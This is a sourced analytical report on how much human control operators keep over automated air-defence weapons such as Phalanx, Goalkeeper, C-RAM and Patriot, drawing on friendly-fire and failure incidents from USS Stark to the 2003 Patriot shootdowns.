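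In 18 seconds, an operator who was already paying attention could check whether the ship's main radar had the same track and whether the object had answered an IFF query. The operator could also talk briefly with the tactical action officer about friendly aircraft on that bearing, but would probably not have time to radio an unknown aircraft and wait for its pilot to reply. In eight seconds, the operator could glance at one display and use the override. Any good reason to refuse would have to be something the operator already knew, such as that a friendly jet was about to pass overhead.

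The operator can still stop the gun after it opens fire, during the 12 or five seconds that remain. But a person needs roughly a second to notice and react, and a 60-round burst at the higher rate is over by then. The override is therefore an unreliable way to save the first friendly aircraft the gun fires on, though it might save a second.

These times are approximate, and FAS lists the gun's range as classified. The gap between the engagement distance and the effective range is partly due to the time bullets take to fly. A round that meets the slower missile at 1,490 metres has to leave the barrel when the missile is about 1,900 metres away, or about 2,400 metres for the faster missile. The gun may engage earlier than this to correct its aim with the first rounds. A captain willing to give up this correction could gain almost six seconds against the slower missile, but less than two against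 the faster one.

Better warning would help more. A radar 15 metres up can detect a missile flying five metres above the waves once it is about 25 kilometres away; beyond that, the curve of the Earth hides it. From there the slower missile takes about 83 seconds to arrive, and the faster one 37. If the main radar picks up the missile at once, the crew can do most of its checking before Phalanx has ranked the threat. But if six of the slower missiles arrived together, the crew would have only three seconds for each in the 18 seconds before the gun engages.

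The United States argued in its August 2018 paper that less human involvement can be more appropriate for systems like Phalanx, because the machine hits incoming projectiles much faster and more accurately than a gunner could. That is a good argument for letting the computer aim, but a weaker one for letting it decide to fire, since the computer also aims in manual mode and the sailor only has to press a button. A sailor who expected an attack could easily do that within 18 seconds.

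Automatic fire is easier to justify when the crew doesn't expect an attack, when the missile is supersonic, or when there are several missiles. A sailor five hours into a quiet watch may need most of those 18 seconds just to understand what is happening.

### The Dutch Goalkeeper

Goalkeeper, a Dutch gun from the company now called Thales Nederland, does the same job with larger ammunition. It fires 30-millimetre rounds from seven barrels at 4,200 a minute. According to Defense Industry Daily, the heavier rounds may help stop fragments of a supersonic missile from hitting the ship, but the gun takes up more space and is harder to install.

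Janes, the defence publisher, calls Goalkeeper "fully autonomous". According to Shephard Media's *Thales wins Netherlands Goalkeeper modification contract*, Goalkeeper automatically detects and tracks targets, opens fire, assesses kills and moves on to the next target. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by the US Navy and General Dynamics that Phalanx is the only close-in weapon system in service that can carry out the whole sequence by itself.

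The Dutch government's advisers on the Advisory Council on International Affairs (2015) and a committee of international lawyers discussed the Goalkeeper gun in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They wrote that operators control it but that it can also select and engage targets independently, and they classed it as a weapon with a human on the loop. They accepted that, because engagements are so short, the people in charge might be unable to step in before the gun engaged the wrong target but could shut it down afterwards, or if the software failed or came under cyberattack.

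The advisers concluded that a commander makes the definitive decision to use force earlier, when choosing to deploy and activate the weapon. The commander therefore has to know how likely the sensors are to misread a signal, and whether the target criteria could allow false targets. The same reasoning applies to Phalanx in automatic mode. This is a demanding standard for a captain, because even one who knows the gun well cannot predict every aircraft that will fly past during the next watch.

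An upgrade to 16 Dutch Goalkeepers was meant to keep them in service until 2025, and the defence ministry set up a project in 2018 to find a replacement.

### C-RAM: the same gun on land

In June 2004, American commanders in Iraq asked for a weapon that could destroy mortar shells in flight. The Army responded by putting Phalanx on a trailer. The first of these guns reached a base in Iraq in May 2005, according to *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, a 2006 assessment by the Pentagon's test office. C-RAM refers to the whole network of radars, alarms and weapons, though many people use the name for the gun alone.

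In March 2006 the gun made the first combat interception by any Phalanx, according to *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM) Delivers on Promises and Saves Lives*, a set of slides by the programme's head of testing (Bloodsworth, 2009). Phalanx had been at sea for 26 years by then, so the earlier evidence that it could stop an attack came from trials. In 2009 the warning network covered 15 bases, but only three had guns.

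When a radar detects a shell, the network sounds an alarm, predicts the shell's path and directs the gun towards it. A shell may be easier to classify than a missile at sea, because it has no engine and follows a curved path that aircraft hardly ever fly. The greater danger is hitting something else in the line of fire. Helicopters and transport aircraft land at bases, and people often live just outside the fence. The Pentagon's test office wrote that the aim was to destroy shells "without causing collateral damage or aircraft fratricide".

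The Army reduced the danger to people on the ground by changing the ammunition. The ship's gun fires solid metal rounds, which fall into the sea if they miss. The land version fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves in the air. This makes a missed shot much less dangerous to people below, but it doesn't protect a helicopter in the line of fire.

Sources disagree about whether a C-RAM operator approves each engagement or can only stop one. The clearest statement from the Army suggests that the operator approves each one. In *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*, an article for the newspaper at Fort Sill, an Army base in Oklahoma, Kenney (2012) writes that the system identifies incoming munitions "with a human operator certifying the target", then sounds the alarm and fires.

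Other accounts describe a human veto. The speaker at the 2016 Red Cross meeting said that a commander could switch C-RAM off, but did not mention approval of each target. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), another paper for the UN talks, calls the land-based Phalanx a "defensive autonomous" weapon. In the Pentagon's usage, that term implies that the weapon can fire without a person approving each target.

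A diagram in Bloodsworth's slides shows the messages that pass between the gun and the command network. The network sends the gun the tracks of shells and aircraft, and a "Fire Permit". So on land, permission to fire can come from outside the gun, from a network that also has the tracks of nearby aircraft. But the diagram doesn't show whether a person grants the permit, or whether each permit covers one shell or everything that arrives in the next hour.

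These accounts are compatible if the gun can fire by itself but Army procedure requires someone to confirm the target first. The American paper would then be describing the weapon's capabilities, while Kenney would be describing how crews learned to use it. The operator would probably check that the track was a real shell and that no aircraft was in the way.

On balance, the Army documents suggest that a person approved each target, at least in 2012. They aren't conclusive, because a news article is not doctrine, and "certifying" could loosely mean watching the screen and not objecting. Procedures have also changed over the years. In 2006 the test office found that crews were using ad hoc tactics they had developed during demonstrations and in Iraq.

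A better source was the slide presentation on C-RAM that the United States gave to the UN talks in 2018. Watts writes that it explained the gun's automatic functions and the operator's part in using them, and he recommends it as a model for Britain. The United States' *Review of potential military applications of related technologies* (2020) still referred other governments to the slides, but they no longer seem to be publicly available.

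Even if the operator approves each target, there is little time to do so. A mortar shell is often in the air for 20 or 30 seconds. The radar takes some of that time to detect it, and the gun's rounds take 3.69 seconds to travel 2,000 metres, according to NavWeaps. That might leave the operator about ten seconds, enough to check the screen for aircraft but not to investigate anything unusual.

The operator also knows that a refusal could get people killed. Staff Sergeant Alberto Marcillo told Kenney that he was asleep in a tent in Iraq in 2007 when incoming rounds woke him. He heard the alarm and the gun, and then explosions in the air instead of on the ground. He believed the gun had saved his life.

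The Army may have records that show how often operators refuse. Bloodsworth describes a team on duty around the clock that analysed every C-RAM event, success or failure, and usually finished the major ones within a day. If the team's data, which were classified, included the operator's actions, the Army could count the refusals and check whether they were right.

The operator's approval may matter more now that C-RAM is also meant for use against drones. U.S. Central Command's *Counter Rocket, Artillery and Mortars System Test Fire* (2025), a captioned photograph of a test firing in October 2025, describes the gun as a weapon against drones as well as incoming projectiles. Nobody is likely to mistake a friendly aircraft for a falling mortar shell, but an American drone returning to base may look much like an attacking one. The operator also has more time to check, since a drone flying at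 50 metres a second takes 40 seconds to cover the last 2,000 metres.

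## Accidents and failures with ships' automatic guns

Missiles hit the American frigate Stark in 1987 and the Israeli corvette Hanit in 2006 while each ship's Phalanx was in standby, powered on but not engaging targets. Phalanx guns on two other ships hit friendly forces. The gun on the American frigate Jarrett hit the battleship Missouri in 1991, and the one on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American aircraft in 1996. Officials investigated or described all four incidents, some in much more detail than others.

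### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 of the crew. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation. The copy of his report that the U.S. Navy (2018) released contains many of his findings of fact but none of the opinions he drew from them. It is still an unusually detailed public record of what a crew did with Phalanx during an attack.

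Sharp found that the gun was in standby the whole time. The sailor who operated it had left the combat information centre at about 8.50 pm to go to the toilet. A senior technician had given him permission, but he hadn't told the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief. He was still away when the first missile hit 19 minutes later.

The captain, Glenn Brindel, had told Moncrief at about 8.15 to watch an Iraqi aircraft flying south closely. At 9.03, when it was 43 nautical miles away, a sailor asked to radio a warning, and Moncrief replied, "No, wait". Two minutes later the pilot turned towards the ship, and nobody in the room noticed. The pilot fired the first missile at about 9.07 and the second about a minute later.

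Moncrief spotted the turn at about the time of the first launch. He had an officer call the captain and then take over the weapons control console, and he ordered radio warnings to the pilot. But neither he nor the technician switched Phalanx even to manual mode. A lookout saw the first missile coming and called out a warning, which reached a sailor in the combat information centre but not Moncrief.

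The two minutes between launch and impact were long enough to change a gun's mode, but no operator was at the controls and the crew did not expect an attack. According to Sharp, Moncrief saw little or no chance that the Iraqi pilot would fire on the ship.

Three days after the attack, Brindel told reporters that the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that weren't hostile. The Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* also reports him saying that the crew was switching it to automatic when the first missile exploded. Sharp's findings contradict the claim about switching, as well as Brindel's statement that he was in the command centre during the attack. Sharp found that he had gone to his cabin. Brindel is therefore a good source for his own policy but not for what the gun was doing that night.

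The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* gives a third version, in which the crew put the gun into standby at about 9.08. Phalanx was not ready to fire by itself in any of these accounts. Sharp's published findings do not identify who left it in standby or explain why that person chose a lower setting than the captain's usual one.

Investigators suspected early on that the gun was faulty, according to the Associated Press' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. An official told the agency that Phalanx should have sounded alarms even in manual. Standby may also explain why it didn't, since a gun in that mode would not be expected to sound them.

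Phalanx had also intermittently failed one of its routine tests because a wire in the barrel's elevation circuits was wrongly connected. Brindel knew about the failures but didn't report them, because his combat systems officer had told him that the gun would work in "battle short", a setting for running equipment despite a fault. The crew should have fired the gun every month to calibrate it, but they hadn't done so since 22 March. They wrongly believed they could do this only in an area approved for gunnery.

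Even in automatic mode, Phalanx might not have saved Stark. The missiles came from about 30 degrees to the left of the bow, and the ship never turned to give its weapons a clear line of fire. On frigates of this class Phalanx stands towards the stern, on the hangar roof, so the superstructure may have blocked its fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes Sharp's conclusion that the combat system, properly used, could have defended the ship "without requiring the ship to absorb the first hit". But Sharp was writing about all the ship's defences together, including longer-range missiles and decoys.

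The Navy reprimanded Brindel and Moncrief, and both left the service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*.

### INS Hanit, 2006

On 14 July 2006, two days into Israel's war with Hezbollah, a C-802 missile struck the stern of the Israeli corvette Hanit at 8.45 pm, killing four sailors. The ship was less than ten miles off the Lebanese coast, and most of the crew were at a Sabbath dinner. The U.S. Naval Institute's *US Navy Hezbollah attack lessons LCS* (2006) lists the ship's defences as 64 Barak anti-missile missiles, a Phalanx gun, decoys and jamming equipment.

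The navy's first explanation resembled Brindel's. Brigadier-General Noam Page said the next day that the ship had a system that could automatically intercept any approaching missile or aircraft, but that the navy had left it off because many Israeli aircraft were nearby. Page's description could fit either Barak or Phalanx. Greenberg, in *Inquiry*, also quotes navy sources who said they would have switched the system on if they had known Hezbollah had such missiles.

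A later inquiry under Nir Maor, a reserve officer, found that the decision had been less orderly. According to Greenberg's *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat*, an officer aboard switched off some of the defences about an hour before the attack without telling the ship's commander. Opall-Rome's *Israel Navy Faults Humans, Not Technology, for Ship Attack* reported that Barak was deactivated, while Phalanx was fully functional but in standby.

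The same officer probably set both systems. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t Blame the Ship* quotes a Defense News report that an electronic warfare officer had put the "active defense systems" into standby. But Katz, in *Halutz wont oust Navy officers*, names only Barak as the system this officer turned off. The officer's seniority is also uncertain, since Katz calls him low-ranking while The Jerusalem Post described a "senior naval officer".

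The navy's commander, David Ben-Bashat, attributed the officer's behaviour to the navy's general assessment, which did not anticipate a missile. One officer had raised the possibility that morning, but others had dismissed it as imaginary. An officer who saw friendly jets overhead and believed that the enemy had no anti-ship missiles would have good reason to turn off a weapon that might hit the jets.

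Ben-Bashat also argued that the missile would have hit Hanit even with everything switched on, because two other ships had detected it and mistaken it for Israeli aircraft. This argument is strong if Phalanx had been in manual mode, since its operator would probably have made the same mistake, but weaker if it had been in automatic mode, where it can fire without anyone recognising the missile. Ben-Bashat was defending a service under heavy criticism, and Opall-Rome reported that Barak was in perfect condition to stop the missile if the crew had left it on.

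Israel's chief of staff, Dan Halutz, reprimanded Hanit's commander and barred him from a combat post in his next assignment. Halutz also punished the electronics officer, who had changed the settings without telling the commander, by removing him from his job and barring him from serving on ships.

### Did the US Navy require automatic mode after Stark?

Cole writes in *The Phalanx CIWS Fires 75 Rounds Per Second* that the US Navy changed its doctrine after the attack on the Stark and required Phalanx to be in automatic mode in combat zones, but he gives no source. Sharp's report records that the Navy modified its rules of engagement after the attack, but it doesn't connect the changes with Phalanx's modes.

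Parken (2023), in *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, describes the battleship Missouri shelling the coast of Kuwait on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. Before dawn, Iraqi troops fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at it. Although the ship was plainly in a combat zone, its four Phalanx guns were in standby, and the crew switched them to automatic during the attack. This makes it doubtful that ships follow a strict rule of keeping the guns on automatic in combat zones.

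Parken's detail about the guns comes from a history blog, so it isn't strong evidence, but it is more specific than Cole's statement. If the detail is right, the Navy either had no such rule by 1991 or let captains make exceptions. Jarrett, which was escorting Missouri that day, did have its gun in automatic mode. The difference between the two ships looks more like captains' discretion than a general order, and Cole's claim remains unconfirmed.

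The missile attack on Missouri also shows that leaving guns on standby doesn't always end in disaster. The crew of an American A-6 aircraft saw the launches and reported them, so the ship had a warning that Stark's officers never received. One missile fell into the sea, the British destroyer Gloucester shot down the other, and the Phalanx guns didn't fire.

### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri, 1991

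Later that day Jarrett's Phalanx fired on its own and hit Missouri. The battleship had released chaff, a cloud of reflective material that draws radar-guided missiles away from a ship. Jarrett was two or three miles to Missouri's left. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, Jarrett's gun was in automatic mode when it "malfunctioned" and fired a quick burst at the chaff. About four rounds struck the battleship. One went through a thin metal bulkhead and a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

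The Defense Department's account places the burst during the Silkworm attack. Parken places it in the afternoon, during a false alarm, after the British destroyer Exeter saw smoke from a burning oil well and warned the other ships that a missile was probably coming. Parken's version seems more likely, because he separates the two alarms and gives a different position for the British ships in each. The Defense Department was mainly interested in whether veterans had been exposed to depleted uranium, and the only witness it mentions is Missouri's former executive officer.

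Phalanx wrongly treated the chaff as a target. A cloud of chaff drifts with the wind, so it should be much too slow to pass Phalanx's speed test. This supports the Defense Department's account that the system "malfunctioned", though the account gives no cause. Alternatively, the radar might have misread the cloud's movement as it spread, in which case every part could have been working and the design would be at fault. Nobody appears to have published a technical report that would settle this.

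No one on Jarrett had to approve the burst, and it was probably over before a sailor could have used the override. The crew had earlier chosen automatic mode, which made sense while Iraqi missiles were a danger. Missouri's crew also contributed to the accident by releasing chaff between the two ships. Phalanx's published target criteria cover an object's movement but not what lies behind it, so someone had to consider the risk to Missouri before the alarm came.

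### JS Yugiri, 1996

On 4 June 1996, during a multinational exercise in the Pacific, an American A-6E towed a target past the destroyer Yugiri for its gunners, who shot down the aircraft instead. Both aviators ejected, and a boat from Yugiri picked them up within minutes.

A Japanese navy official at first suggested a mechanical problem, the Associated Press' *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported. That October, the Japanese Defense Agency's inquiry instead found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to notice the mistake, according to the Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

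An aircraft reaches the gun's range before the target it is towing, so the officer's main task was to wait. How long depends on the length of the cable, which is disputed. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that American officials put the target about two and a half miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese official said the cable was only 100 metres long. At the aircraft's speed of 340 knots, the target would have been roughly 25 seconds behind by the American figure, or little more than half a second by the Japanese one. The American figure is easier to believe, because few pilots would let a ship fire live rounds 100 metres behind them.

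The exercise also added some pressure, because it was meant to test how quickly the crew could identify the aircraft and then find and engage the target. An officer who wanted a fast time had a reason to give the order early.

Only one source seems to say whether the gun was in manual or automatic mode. The National Security Journal's *The U.S. Navy’s Last Line of Defense Is an Autonomous Gun* says it was in manual and that the officer gave the order while the aircraft was still within the gun's range. The article is weak evidence because it cites no document and mixes up the shootdown with the chaff incident. Its account does fit the official finding, since a gun in automatic needs no order to fire at each target. But "the order to fire" might also be a loose description of an order to switch the gun to automatic.

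If the gun was in manual mode, a human was in the loop and the gun still shot down a friendly aircraft. The radar had tracked a real aircraft accurately enough for the gun to hit it. The weather was good, so the crew probably had a clear view, and they knew that an American aircraft would be there. But the officer who gave the order did not know the aircraft's position relative to the gun's range. The inquiry found that the officer could have obtained this information by making contact first.

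### The Red Sea since 2024

On 30 January 2024, the American destroyer Gravely shot down an anti-ship cruise missile that the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had fired towards the Red Sea. CENTCOM (2024), the American command for the region, announced this without naming the weapon. Four US officials then told CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* that the missile came within a mile of the ship before Phalanx stopped it. It was the first time a ship had needed Phalanx since the Navy began shooting down Houthi missiles in late 2023. American destroyers had shot down earlier missiles at eight miles or more.

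A senior defence official quoted in Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* confirmed the incident but wouldn't explain why the ship had used Phalanx when it carried several longer-range weapons. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that the official also rejected the idea that the Houthis' missiles had become more sophisticated. Something may instead have gone wrong in the ship's outer defences, or the crew may have recognised the missile late. Another official refused to discuss the interception with The War Zone, according to its *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*.

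None of these reports says which mode the gun was in. Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, calls Phalanx "automated", but the word describes the gun and would still apply if a sailor had pressed the button. A missile flying a little below the speed of sound covers a nautical mile in about six seconds, so automatic mode is the best guess, especially for a ship that expected attacks. But the distance doesn't prove it, because the crew could have approved the engagement when the missile was further out.

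The British destroyer Diamond had used its guns earlier in this campaign than Gravely. On 9 January 2024 it shot down seven drones using guns and missiles, according to The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer*. Diamond carries other guns besides Phalanx, so the guns may not have been fired automatically.

The danger to friendly aircraft that worried Brindel remains. In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet with a missile after the ship's crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile, as Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts.

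### Choices made before a target appeared

| Ship | Phalanx setting | Who chose it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | Standby | Not public; the captain said he normally used manual | The captain feared that automatic might hit friendly aircraft |
| Jarrett, 1991 | Automatic | Not public | Probably the threat from Iraqi missiles |
| Yugiri, 1996 | Perhaps manual | Not public | Live-fire exercise |
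| Hanit, 2006 | Standby | Probably an electronic warfare officer | No missile expected; Israeli aircraft nearby |
| Gravely, 2024 | Not public | Not public | Not public |

On Stark, Hanit and Jarrett, people made their most important decision about the gun before there was anything to shoot at. Stark's and Hanit's guns could not fire at the incoming missiles unless somebody changed the setting, and Jarrett's crew had almost no chance to stop their gun once it had locked on to the chaff. On Yugiri, by contrast, the officer made his mistake when giving the order to fire.

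Three cases out of four are weak evidence. The public hears mainly about serious failures. If a sailor in manual mode refused a bad target, or a captain changed the mode just in time, newspapers would probably never report it. Stark's crew also made so many other mistakes that the setting may not have decided the outcome. The cases show that an early choice can settle what happens later, but not how often it does.

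These incidents are even weaker evidence about which setting is safer. Forty-one people died on the two ships with guns in standby, and nobody died when the other two guns hit unintended targets. But two aviators survived Yugiri's fire only because they had time to eject. There is also no public record of how many hours ships spend in each setting, so nobody outside the navies can compare the risks.

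Stark and Hanit also both had commanders who apparently did not know how their weapons were set. Brindel said his gun was in manual, but it was in standby, and Hanit's commander didn't know that an officer had switched off part of his ship's defences. The Dutch government's advisers placed the definitive decision to use force with the commander who activates the weapon. That can work only if the commander knows how the weapon is set.

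## Operators of automated air defence missiles: Patriot and Aegis

Patriot is the US Army's main air defence missile. Aegis is the system of radars, computers and missiles on US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Both reach much further than a close-in gun, and both have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft while people watched the screens or gave the orders. Investigators examined these accidents more closely than most involving ships' guns, which makes them the best public evidence of how operators respond when a computer reports a threat.

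### How Patriot came to fire by itself

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van in which two soldiers sit side by side at screens. A command post coordinates the batteries in a battalion. The computer classifies each object the radar tracks, for example as a friendly aircraft, an unknown aircraft or a ballistic missile, and displays a symbol for it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and later studied its accidents for the Army. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

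One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a short-lived American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft were unlikely to fly that high, but Patriot works in a lower and busier part of the sky. When it entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

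The 1991 Gulf War changed this. Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to work through each step, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army ended the war convinced that it worked, but UPI (2003) reports that in 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, put the interception rate at about 9 per cent.

When American and British forces invaded Iraq in 2003, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, it had no assigned role against aircraft. But it could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign and Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to each hostile missile.

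With that ratio, even a very accurate computer will raise many false alarms. If Patriot's computer had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have displayed about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and almost a third of the missile symbols would have been friendly aircraft. American Patriot units actually made 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi missiles and two that shot down friendly aircraft.

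### The British Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the official inquiry, reports that the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and received no reply, so they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

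The computer had applied its target criteria correctly, but the criteria were too broad. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and the Tornado's flight path met these criteria when the aircraft began its descent. The British board thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The IFF query failed for two reasons. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had probably lost power, and the cockpit gave no warning of this. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery had not loaded them. The query was also a weaker check than it seemed. The computer already counted the lack of an IFF reply as evidence that the object was a missile, so asking again gave the crew little new information.

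Battalion headquarters had a wider picture of the sky and would have been a better source. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery.

Sources disagree about the battery's mode. Breaking Defense reported that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, but according to the ministry's summary, the crew launched the missile and had about a minute to decide. The board had witness statements from American personnel, so its account is better evidence about this battery. Both accounts could be right if the battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles but needed a person's command to fire at an anti-radiation missile.

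How much time the operators had is also uncertain. FlightGlobal reported that they had less than a minute and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. Hawley (2007) gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study of how the Army had dealt with human factors in the system, but he may have been counting only the last part of the sequence.

If the crew did have a minute, waiting might have saved the Tornado, because the board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its path changed. An earlier simulation described by UPI supports this. Crews who waited 60 seconds before firing were 86 per cent less likely to shoot down friendly aircraft, and no more hostile aircraft got through. But the simulation dealt with aircraft that had strayed from their routes, and a crew that waited a minute to identify a real anti-radiation missile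 could be killed by it.

US Central Command found that the crew had followed procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But the British board listed those procedures among the causes. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

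### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*.

UPI cites a Washington Post report that the battery's crew had taken cover from artillery and left the system in an automatic firing mode. If so, the operators who were meant to be "on the loop" weren't at their screens to see what the radar had locked on to. The evidence is a newspaper report from the weeks after the incident, and the Defense Science Board's public summary doesn't mention it. The Patriot didn't fire, and the lock alone doesn't show that it was about to.

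According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot believed the radar belonged to an enemy missile site. Like the crew that shot down the Tornado, he was warned of a threat but had no reliable way to tell whether it came from his own side. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot "did the right thing". Some of the pilot's colleagues no longer trusted Patriot. One F-16 pilot, quoted by the website Trench Art, said that Patriots had been locking on to them regularly and that there was now one fewer radar doing so.

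### The F/A-18 and the order to make ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told Patriot batteries to keep their launchers in standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each shot. A senior British officer assured his aircrews that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement".

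Shortly after midnight on 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White near Karbala as he flew his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the fullest account of what the operators saw. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had travelled with the battalion before the shootdown, but his account of that night relies on unnamed sources. The screen at Echo Battery showed a ballistic missile launched from inside Iraq and heading for the battery's position.

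Other units seemed to confirm the track. According to US Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a second battery and the command post detected what they took to be the same missile. The operators became "increasingly confident" as the reports agreed. But Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The same interference may affect several radars in an area, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence of a real missile than it seems.

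The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command post, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare to fire. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either didn't know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure. But in The Washington Post's account of the official summary, the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley had studied documents from the boards of inquiry, and Riggs also describes an order that set off an automatic launch, so their version is more likely.

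The operators could have opened a display showing whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Riggs says the Patriots had left the launcher before anyone could check the display. Checking would have helped if the computer had mislabelled White's jet, but might not have if, as Hawley believes, the track was a ghost, with no real object behind it. On his account, the interceptor flew to the predicted position, searched for a missile that did not exist and found White's aircraft.

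Crews could still refuse to fire. About 100 miles further south, Alpha Battery's screen showed White's wingman as another ballistic missile. Alpha received an order to launch, but its officers waited, examined the flight data and held their fire. The next day, Echo's screen showed 15 missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had the authority to shoot, but its officers held their fire because they no longer trusted the system. Riggs seems to be the only source for both episodes, which are rare public examples of operators rejecting a target. Alpha had more time to decide than Echo had on the first night, and by the next day Echo had seen the system fail.

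Other soldiers had seen the Patriot system fail before the war. An internal Army report says that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks but that nobody told Patriot units in Kuwait. Riggs saw an employee of the manufacturer, Raytheon, burst into the battalion's operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. Raytheon's training simulator could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them.

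None of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working when White died, which limited what investigators could establish. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board was judging with hindsight. Central Command announced in December 2004 that it would not discipline anyone.

### Boredom, trust and rote drills

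In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that they mostly can't. People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and when something unusual happens they need time to understand the situation before they can step in.

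This loss of vigilance may make an operator miss the symbol, whereas an operator with automation bias sees it and believes it. In both shootdowns the operators saw the symbol, so the cases are better evidence of automation bias. The two problems are linked, though, because an operator who has followed the friendly aircraft all night has more reason to doubt a missile symbol that suddenly appears. By 2003 fewer operators could follow aircraft this well. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let some of these skills atrophy.

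Hawley traces the crews' trust in the system to their Army training. Tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the results did not reach the people who wrote the training courses. Crews qualified by performing set drills correctly, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in important posts. It also told crews to trust the system "without question". An operator who objected to the missile symbol would have gone against this training. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever mode it is in.

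Hawley had warned the Army about this in 1992, so he had some stake in seeing the accidents as proof. Training was also only part of the problem, since a better-trained crew in Kuwait would still have lacked the IFF codes and a proper link to headquarters. The Defense Science Board put poor IFF performance first in its list of shortfalls, followed by weak communication between air defence systems. The crews' training is probably why they didn't doubt what they saw, but without the missing equipment they would have struggled to settle any doubt in time.

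Hawley does not want to abolish automatic mode either. He thinks crews need it when many ballistic missiles arrive together, and warns that operators who trust a system too little can also get people killed. The nine Iraqi missiles that Patriots engaged caused no damage or deaths.

### USS Vincennes: the data were right

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Patriot with Aegis to show that training, doctrine and procedures can make automation bias more or less likely. However, the most famous Aegis accident involved almost the opposite of automation bias.

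On 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, had authorised the launch himself, so a human was in the loop.

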